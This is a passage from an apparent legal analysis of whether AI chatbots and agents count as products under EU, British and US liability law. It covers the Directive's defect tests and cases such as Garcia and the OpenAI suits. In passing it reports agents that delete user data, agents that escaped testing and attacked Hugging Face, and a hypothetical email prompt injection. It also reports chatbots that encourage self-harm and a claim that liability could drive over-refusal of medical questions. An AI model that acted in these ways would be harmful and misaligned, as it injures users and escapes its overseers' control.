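This category covers the consumer chat app more fully than any of the earlier ones, because the developer's duties apply even when no bank or listed high-risk purpose is involved. If the model contributed to a user's death or serious injury, a developer that has signed the Code must report it to the AI Office within ten or fifteen days of learning of the model's role. The AI Office can then demand changes or impose a fine, but it can't order the developer to compensate the user. SB 53 usually wouldn't require a report of the same injury unless the developer had lost control of the model.

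## AI as a product in European liability law

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The Directive treats software as a product, however the customer gets it. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) mention software on a device, in the cloud and sold as a service. A frontier model that runs on a host's machines therefore counts as a product, and so does the app through which a consumer uses it.

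The Directive covers products that reach the market, or enter commercial use for the first time, from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which apply to "movables". Lawyers have disagreed about whether that term includes software supplied without a disk or device.

Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. If an integrator builds such a model into a commercial app, the integrator, not the volunteers who wrote the model, is liable for its defects. A company that publishes a model's weights to win customers for its paid services would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

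### Countries that have not changed their law

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) records that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, and Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken early steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Austria has since consulted on a draft, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

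In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't enforce the Directive directly against a company. The existing national law, based on the 1985 rules, continues to apply. Judges must interpret it in line with the new Directive as far as its wording allows, and some may accept that "movables" includes an app on a remote server. If the court doesn't, the person may be able to sue the state for the loss its delay caused, but that process is slow.

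### What the injured person must prove

Only a natural person has a claim, although heirs can inherit it and an insurer that has paid for the damage can take it over. The damage must be one of these:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the product itself or property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

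Psychological harm matters for chatbots because conversation alone can cause it. The harm must affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment, so ordinary distress doesn't qualify. The claimant can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, plus compensation for pain and suffering where national law allows it.

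PocketOS could not claim under these rules after an agent deleted its database, because it is a company and used the data for business. A family whose agent deleted its photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, unless it could restore them from a backup for free.

The claimant must then show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's design, presentation, foreseeable uses and intended users. Foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable, such as predictable misuse by children. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe, so a line under the chat box saying that answers may be wrong won't defeat a claim.

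This test works best for a fixed flaw, such as a cracked brake disc. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the test is hard to apply to AI products because they exhibit behaviour. Courts have standards for how people and companies should behave, but not for how products should. The Directive's recitals partly address this by stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. They don't specify how often a model may give a dangerous answer before it counts as defective.

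Suppose two million people ask an app about medicines each week, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. About 200 people a week would get dangerous advice. The app maker would point to the 9,999 safe answers. The claimant would reply that a bottling company is liable for the one bottle in 10,000 that explodes, however good the others are. But that bottle differs from the others, whereas every user of the app has the same software. The court would have to decide whether the public can expect a lower error rate, probably by looking at other models' error rates and the cost of a better safeguard.

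### Evidence and presumptions

An injured user can't see the developer's test results or the instructions that the app maker sent with each question. If the user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. Such disclosure is a big change in countries where parties to a lawsuit rarely have to hand over internal documents. The defendant can't refuse on the grounds that the evidence contains trade secrets, but the court can restrict who sees them.

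The disclosure order covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the user sues just the app maker, they may be unable to get the developer's release records, because the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A user therefore has good reason to sue the developer as well. Records of conversations can also be deleted before the user sues. AWS keeps prompts and outputs for some Claude models for up to 30 days, while an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be held liable.

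A court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will probably count as such rules once they apply, but they won't help the user of an ordinary chat app. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

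The most useful presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the product is likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The recitals list machine learning as a source of this difficulty and state that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions, for example by showing that a safe version gives the same answer and that the answer is correct.

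Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make this presumption easier to obtain. The Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so a court may have to decide whether the two countries can adopt that wording.

### Updates and learning after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence makes sense for a kettle that somebody damages years later. For software, the Directive removes it if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, such as an update, a connected service or a missing security fix.

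"Control" is very broad here. A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates or authorises another company to supply them. An integrator that builds an app on a rented model has in practice agreed to the developer supplying that model. If the developer then changes the model without notice, the integrator will find it hard to argue that the resulting defect was outside its control, even though it could neither see nor stop the change. The injured user doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake.

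A missing security fix can also make a product defective. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an assistant that reads the email follows them and deletes the user's family photographs. If the app maker knew about the weakness and left it open, it can't avoid liability by blaming the attacker, because a third party's actions don't reduce what it owes the user. A user's own carelessness, such as refusing to install a fix on their own computer, can reduce or eliminate their compensation. But users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so this argument will seldom help the app maker.

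Updates can also bring an older product under the new law. The Directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the day of the modification, and a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. Where product-safety law already sets a test, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that test applies. For other software, the change must affect the product's performance, purpose or type in a way its maker hadn't foreseen in the first risk assessment, and must also alter or increase the danger. A chat app launched in 2025 could come under the new rules in 2027 if its maker gives it a much more capable model that can act on the user's accounts.

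A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims expire. For injuries that are slow to appear, the period can be 25 years.

### Who can be a defendant

The injured person can sue several companies over the same damage. The table applies the Directive to the usual parties in an AI supply chain, with the less certain entries marked.

| Party | Why it may be liable | Its best defence |
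|---|---|---|
| Integrator that makes the app | Manufacturer, answerable for its own work and for the components it builds in | The app was as safe as the public can expect |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a defective component | The app's design or the integrator's instructions caused the defect |
| Company that first supplies a foreign product in the EU | Importer, if the manufacturer is outside the EU | It did not place the product on the market |
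| Host | Possibly a component maker, if its own filter is defective; otherwise perhaps a distributor | As a distributor, it named its supplier or a liable company in the EU within a month |
| Customer firm | Manufacturer, if it sells the app under its own name or substantially modifies it | A part it did not modify caused the damage (only for a modifier) |

An American developer may sell through a European subsidiary, which would then be the obvious importer. If a European host is the first to offer the model in the EU, the host could be the importer instead. An importer is strictly liable, like a manufacturer. A distributor is liable only if the injured person can't find a responsible company in the EU and the distributor doesn't help identify one in time.

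The developer's defence will probably cause most of the disputes between companies. Suppose an app maker instructs the model to play the user's devoted friend and never break character, and the model stays in character when the user describes a plan for self-harm. The developer would blame the instruction. The app maker would answer that a safe model should drop the role in an emergency, whatever its instructions. To decide, the court would need the system prompt, the developer's guidance to integrators and tests of the same model with and without the instruction.

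The user doesn't have to wait for the result of that dispute. If both companies are liable, each owes the full amount. When a court awards €400,000 and the app maker has only €50,000, the user can collect the full €400,000 from the developer. A company that has paid can seek a contribution from the others under national law. An exception meant to protect start-ups lets small software companies agree in advance with their business customers that those customers won't seek a contribution from them, but a frontier developer is too large to use it.

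Under the Directive, no contract can exclude or limit what the companies owe the injured person, and that includes the app's terms. National law can't cap the amount either.

Under the development-risk defence, manufacturers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, whatever they themselves knew. Under the recitals, this test covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so the maker of a hosted model can't rely only on what researchers knew at its release. Developers may argue that nobody can predict a particular answer. This argument looks weak for failures that researchers have described many times, such as false medical advice, but it could succeed for a kind of failure that no test had yet revealed. The Directive also lets countries remove the defence. Finland plans to continue excluding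 it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

### Whether a harmful answer is a defect or just information

The most difficult question about chatbots is whether their answers count as information. According to the Directive's recitals, information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. If a chatbot's answer is information, a user who follows it and gets hurt has no claim under the Directive, even though the chatbot itself is a product.

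The leading case concerns a column on treating rheumatic pain, published in December 2016 by an Austrian newspaper, the Kronen-Zeitung. According to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*, the columnist recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article did not make the newspaper a defective product, so the publisher was not strictly liable, according to the press release on its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021).

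2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) explains that the Court in *Krone* treated the advice as a service, which the 1985 Directive didn't cover. The Court also rejected the idea that the advice had become part of the newspaper, because whether a product is defective depends on its inherent characteristics; the paper and ink were not defective. *Krone* interpreted the old law, but the new recital on information is similar.

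Suppose a chatbot gives someone the same advice about horseradish. An app maker would argue that the user has read the same words and suffered the same injury as the newspaper's reader, and that strict liability shouldn't depend on whether a columnist or a computer wrote them. An e-book is exempt even though software displays it. The app maker could add that a general chatbot answers questions on every subject. If the company were strictly liable for each false sentence, it might make the chatbot refuse all medical questions, including those where a good answer would get someone to a doctor sooner. The user could still sue for negligence.

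The user would reply that a newspaper only carries advice that somebody else wrote, while a chatbot generates it. The tendency to give dangerous answers is an inherent characteristic of the product because it is built into the model, and only a change to the software can remove it. The legislators expected software to cause damage "through its execution" and expressly included AI systems, many of which only display a result. If every displayed result were exempt as information, software that shows a nurse the wrong dose would fall outside the Directive, and including AI systems would achieve very little.

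The user can also argue from the recitals, which treat a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system, though traffic data is information by any ordinary meaning. The legislators therefore can't have meant to exempt all information. The app maker could reply that traffic data goes to a device, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to a person who can decide whether to believe it.

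The user has the better argument when the complaint is about how the product behaves across many conversations. An app that encourages delusions for weeks, or has no safeguard for users who mention suicide, has a design fault that a court can examine without judging whether any one sentence is true. The app maker has its best case when an otherwise reliable chatbot makes one factual mistake, since that is closest to the misprint in *Krone*. The user can still try to show through repeated tests that the mistake recurs. Cases about agents are easier, because an agent that deletes files or orders the wrong medicine has itself acted, without a reader having to follow its advice.

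National courts could disagree about this for years. In *Krone*, the Court gave its judgment about four and a half years after the newspaper column appeared. If a case about an injury in early 2027 took as long, the Court would rule in the second half of 2031.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The directive would not have created strict liability. It would mainly have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, where national law let them sue for carelessness.

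The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules. A Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development too, which would address incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped test agents. The centre-right opposed more regulation, and its member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

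The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules because it doesn't compensate anyone. The centre-right's argument about timing is stronger, since the new product rules haven't yet produced a single judgment, and a few early cases would show which injured people they leave without a remedy. Lawmakers won't learn much from those cases about lost money or discrimination, though, because the Directive already excludes both.

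### The British review

Great Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the approach of the EU's 1985 rules. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concludes that the Act's strict liability typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Someone injured by a faulty robot can claim under the Act, while someone injured by a chat app usually has to prove negligence.

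The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, wants to change this. The terms of reference for its review, *Product Liability* (2025), call the Act "no longer fit for purpose". The provisional proposals in its *Product liability* consultation would extend the Act to software, AI systems supplied digitally, and design features of online platforms. They would also cover the destruction of data, set a new framework for psychiatric harm, and let courts presume a defect where the claimant faces exceptional difficulties with evidence. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate, so British users will probably wait until at least 2028 for any change.

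Northern Ireland is different because it has to implement the EU Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Once it does, the same chat app could be a product in Belfast but not in Glasgow. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the UK government has also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for such breaches. That could eventually affect AI suppliers whose poor security lets an attacker in.

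### The rejected borrowers and the injured user

The applicants in the bank case are natural persons, and the assistant is a product, but most of them have no claim under the Directive. An applicant who has to borrow €200,000 from another lender at an interest rate one percentage point higher pays about €2,000 more in the first year. This is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data, and the Directive doesn't cover it. Discrimination doesn't trigger liability under the Directive either, so an applicant whom the assistant rejected because of ethnicity is in the same position. The applicant would have to rely on equality law, data protection law, or a claim for fault against the bank.

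If an applicant develops medically recognised depression after the rejection, the Directive covers that type of damage. The claim would still be difficult, because the test of defect concerns safety and a court may doubt that the public expects loan software to protect an applicant's mental health. The bank can't claim its lost profit, because it isn't a natural person.

The exclusion of lost money also affects agents that handle payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear an AI agent's losses. The Directive wouldn't change that, although it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable if the agent injures somebody.

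The consumer variant mostly falls under the Directive. Suppose the chat app reaches the market in February 2027 in a country with the new law. After a model update, a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the app wrongly answers yes. The user takes both and spends a week in hospital. The user can recover damages for the injury and the lost wages, and can sue both the app maker and the model developer.

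Disclosure might reveal that the old version warned about this combination in 98 of 100 test runs and the new one in only 80. A better earlier version doesn't by itself make the new one defective, but the drop would help the user show that a defect is likely. Neither company could avoid liability by proving that the fault arrived with an update it supplied or authorised. Both would argue that the answer was only information. The user's best reply is that 20 failures in 100 runs show a fault in the software rather than a single wrong sentence. If the court still sided with the companies, the user would have to prove negligence without the presumptions that the AI Liability Directive would have provided.

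## Product or service in American courts

EU legislation defines software as a product. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, so each court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

If a chatbot is a product, an injured user can sue under strict liability, usually for a defective design or a failure to warn. If it is a service, the user normally has to prove negligence. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that treating a chatbot as a product brings in a well-developed body of law, which some consider highly punitive. The category also affects evidence and suppliers. Where states differ, the table uses California's rules, because many of the suits against OpenAI are there.

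| | Product (strict liability) | Service (negligence) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Claimant proves a defective design or a missing warning | Claimant proves a failure to take reasonable care |
| Risks and benefits of a design | Company must justify the design once the claimant shows that it caused the injury | Claimant must show that a careful company would have acted differently |
| Improvements made after the injury | Claimant can use them as evidence of a defect | Claimant can't use them to prove carelessness |
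| Suppliers further up the chain | Liable for a defective component | Liable only if they owed the claimant a duty and were careless |

Claimants don't have to choose between strict liability and negligence at the start of a case. The parents who brought *Raine v. OpenAI* pleaded both, each for design and for missing warnings.

### Why courts kept software out of product law

Strict liability developed around manufactured goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes things like electricity when people distribute and use them similarly. Software doesn't fit this category well because companies often license it instead of selling it, and many used to adapt it for each customer. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the courts' traditional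 reluctance to treat software as a product.

Courts have been even more reluctant to treat ideas and information as products. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed the older cases in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). In several of them, families blamed a killing or a death on a video game, a film or the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. The judges in those cases treated the physical object as a product but not its contents, so a cassette is defective if it catches fire but not if the story on it is violent. Otherwise a publisher that hadn't been careless might have to pay for whatever a reader did after reading a book.

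Apps made that separation harder. In 2022, a person hit by a Lyft driver argued that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea in it. In 2023, one California court said Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in the same state compared some functions of social media platforms to tangible goods. Courts were already divided when the first chatbot case reached them.

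### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 in April 2023 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted to it and believed that the characters, mostly from *Game of Thrones*, were real. Many characters insisted that they were people, and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. His mental health and schoolwork declined. In February 2024, days after his parents had taken his phone away, he found it and exchanged affectionate messages with one of the characters. He asked what would happen if he came home to it right away, it urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

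His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability didn't apply, and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. Garcia answered that an app can have some features of a service and still be a product.

On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly agreed with Garcia. It distinguished her complaints about content, such as the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. It held that the app was a product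 for claims arising from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

That line is clear for an age check, which is separate from anything the model writes. It is much less clear for the mannerisms, because a chatbot's stutter consists entirely of words. If a habit of writing "uhm" is part of the design, a habit of encouraging delusions probably is too. The excluded category might then contain little more than isolated remarks that a company could not have traced to any of its choices.

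Garcia's case didn't depend on the product ruling. The court also allowed her negligence claim, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Her claims for failure to warn and deceptive trade practices survived as well, but the court dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### The claim against Google

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia replied that Google had supplied components. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially took part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective.

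Before they left Google and started Character Technologies, the founders worked on an earlier language model, LaMDA, which Google refused to release to the public on safety and fairness grounds. The court held that Google would not become a supplier just because the app used technology that was similar to LaMDA and that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The court held that these allegations together were enough to support a claim that Google was a supplier.

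The court also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Google's own researchers had warned about the dangers of such models, which supported an inference that Google knew of the defect. Its help went beyond routine business services because Google had tailored it to Character Technologies' needs.

Google was thus both the host and an alleged part-developer, and the ruling has different consequences for each role. A host that rents the same machines to everyone has a good argument that it provides only a routine service. A model developer that sells a standard API can argue that it played no part in designing the app, but that answers only the second kind of component claim. If the model itself is defective, the developer can be liable however little it knew about the app.

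### How far the ruling goes

The court was deciding a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before either side has presented evidence. It had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true and ask only whether they could support a claim. Nobody proved at trial that the app was defective or caused the death.

In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The settlement covered several families' suits. Its terms are undisclosed, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court had earlier declined to certify its ruling for an immediate appeal (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product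 Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), so no higher court reviewed it.

Commentators disagree about the ruling's importance. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads it as confirmation that courts are extending a design-based approach from social media to chatbots. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope. Both could be right, since a persuasive ruling on a first motion doesn't show how a jury or an appeals court would see the evidence.

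The ruling doesn't bind other courts, even in Florida. OpenAI is asking a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Other families and users later sued, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or explained methods of self-harm. On 3 February 2026, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that a judge had granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits, which would pause until a trial judge took over. The coordinated cases are officially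 titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), though this doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). No judge in the coordinated cases appears to have ruled on that description yet.

The rulings so far deal with other matters. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The same day, a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* while related state proceedings continued. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, and the federal case concerns whether it contributed to his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). Both cases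 include strict liability claims, so the two courts could rule differently on the same conversations.

### When a design is defective

Even when a court treats a chatbot as a product, the claimant has to show a defect to hold its maker liable. American courts use two main tests for design defects, and the California Supreme Court adopted both in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines rely on this test, but expresses doubt about whether courts will extend strict liability to language models. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs how likely and how serious the harm is against the cost of a safer design and what users would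 lose by it. Many states require the plaintiff to prove that a feasible alternative design existed.

A safeguard that weakens in long conversations shows how the tests differ. OpenAI acknowledged such a weakness in ChatGPT in a blog post on the day the Raines sued. Suppose an app gives crisis-line details in 99 of 100 test conversations when the user mentions suicide in the first ten messages, but in only 80 of 100 when the user does so after 200 messages.

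A claimant using the first test would argue that people expect a safety feature to keep working, and that those who talk to the app for hours may need it most. The company would reply that ordinary people have no settled expectations about what a language model does after 200 messages. That reply has some force in California, where courts reserve this test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. But a jury doesn't need to understand the model to know that a safeguard shouldn't weaken without warning, so the claimant has a reasonable chance.

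Applying the second test requires numbers. Suppose users mention suicide late in 10,000 long conversations a month, so the safeguard fails in 2,000 of them. The company could add a separate program that reads only the latest twenty messages, so the length of the conversation wouldn't affect it. If the program caught nine in ten of the failures, 200 would remain. Suppose it also interrupted one in 1,000 of the 5 million other long conversations, showing 5,000 people a month a crisis number they don't need. At a fifth of a cent per conversation, it would cost about $10,000 a month.

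A jury would probably consider that a small drawback compared with 1,800 fewer failures. The claimant's choice of alternative can decide the case, however. The jury might decide differently if the claimant's only alternative were to end every conversation after 100 messages, which would also prevent the failures but would cut off millions of people who were in no danger.

The company's other safeguards may provide evidence of feasibility. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This helps the Raines show that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so accurately, since recognising a song lyric is easier than judging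 somebody's state of mind.

A company's later safety changes can also help a claimant. After the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California claimants have been able to use such changes as evidence in strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence. Federal courts exclude them for both purposes.

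### The social media verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case about whether they had designed their platforms to hook young users. The claimant, then 20, blamed Instagram and YouTube for her mental health problems. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the verdict could influence thousands of similar suits.

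The Daily Journal reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of each. Meta's total was therefore $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages.

As in *Garcia*, the claimant focused on the platform's design. But Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked the jury whether YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm. The jury could answer both questions without deciding whether YouTube was a product. For people suing AI companies, the verdict is better evidence that jurors will hold a company responsible for its design than that courts will accept strict liability.

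### Causation, free speech and Section 230

A claimant who proves a defect or carelessness must still show that it caused the injury. In the example of the fading safeguard, the family would have to show that a crisis message would probably have made a difference. The company would point to earlier messages the user had ignored, any history of illness and other people's failures to help. The family would answer that a crisis message might have worked at the moment the app left it out. Conversation logs could show what the app wrote, but the court would still have to decide what the user would have done if the message had appeared.

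The user's own conduct also matters. The Raines' lawyer says that OpenAI blames Adam for breaking its terms of use, but that he used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work. Misuse is a weaker defence when the company could foresee it, and a company that offers a chatbot to teenagers can foresee that some will talk to it about suicide.

A user's crime is harder to attribute to the chatbot, because the user planned it. In one suit over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument would be much weaker if the chat logs showed that the gunman had described the plan.

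OpenAI can also invoke the First Amendment. In *Garcia*, the court accepted that Character Technologies could defend its users' right to receive speech, but found that the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. It drew on a concurring opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves content decisions to an AI tool. The court said only that it wasn't prepared to call the output speech at that stage.

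Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the Florida State shooting has told the court that free speech can't shield OpenAI's conduct. Her argument is stronger against the product's design than against its output. A court can require an age check without suppressing any idea, but holding a company strictly liable for a factual answer comes close to punishing the information itself, which a reader might have found in a library.

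Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a forum when a member posts something harmful. A chatbot writes its own text, so its maker may count as the provider of that information. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* sets out an argument developers could make in reply, that the model only synthesises what others have written, much as a search engine does.

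Most chatbot answers compare poorly to search results, because a search engine sends the reader to somebody else's page, while a chatbot can write a sentence nobody has written before. The defence should work better when a chatbot quotes a website. It might also help an app like Character.AI when users design the characters, though Garcia alleged that even those characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

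### Claims that need no product

Nippon Life's March 2026 suit against OpenAI instead treats ChatGPT as having performed a professional service for the insurer's opponent. Nippon Life had settled a dispute over disability benefits with a woman who then used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. The insurer alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT practised law without a licence.

This framing suits Nippon Life because its loss was the money it spent answering court filings. A strict product claim normally requires an injury or damage to property, so proving that ChatGPT was badly designed wouldn't have helped. But rules on professional licences were written for people, and OpenAI can argue that software that answers legal questions is more like a self-help book than a lawyer. That comparison becomes weaker the more a chatbot tailors its advice and drafts documents for a particular case.

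A later suit applies the same idea to medicine. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Because their daughter died, they could have a claim whether ChatGPT is classed as a product or a service.

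State governments can avoid the question of whether AI is a product or a service. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI told people, particularly parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite the age ratings OpenAI gave its app, an unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and guardrails that users can easily get around. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

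These suits cover behaviour that is hard to challenge with product claims. The states object to poor tax advice, which costs people money but injures nobody, and to agents that act against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, and in September a federal judge sent its case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel.

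When a state sues under consumer-protection law, its case depends on what the company told the public. The state doesn't have to prove that a design caused a particular death, but a company that promised less about safety would be harder to sue. If the state wins, the court may also impose penalties and issue orders without compensating the people who were hurt.

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue their developers under a new federal claim. A company that deploys a system could be liable as its developer would be if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Claimants would no longer have to spend years arguing that software is tangible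 enough to be a product. Developers could still raise a First Amendment defence, because Congress can't remove a constitutional right by statute.

### Which label fits better

The service label fits the way a chatbot responds, because it writes a new answer for each person, as an adviser does. The law has generally judged advisers by whether they took reasonable care. No company can test every conversation in advance, and strict liability for each harmful sentence could also make chatbots refuse to answer useful questions, as it could under the EU directive. Injured users can still win compensation by proving negligence, as the social media verdict showed. American claimants can usually demand the defendant's internal documents, so they can often find out how much care the company took.

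A chatbot's maker works like a manufacturer. Unlike an adviser, who studies one client's problem, it designs one system and releases it to millions of people, who can neither inspect nor change it. It can also spread the cost of injuries across all its customers.

Product law also handles long supply chains better than negligence law does. Suppose a developer changes a model after reasonable tests, and an app maker that received no notice keeps using it. If the new version injures somebody, each company may be able to show that it took reasonable care, which would leave the injured person with nothing under negligence law. Under strict liability, the injured person can recover for a defect without proving that either company was careless.

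In American courts, as under the EU directive, it makes sense to apply product liability to faults that recur across conversations and negligence to an isolated wrong answer. *Garcia* roughly supports this approach, but it distinguishes design from expression. A distinction between recurring and isolated faults would be easier to apply, because engineers can measure how often a fault recurs.

### The injured user and the bank's lost profits

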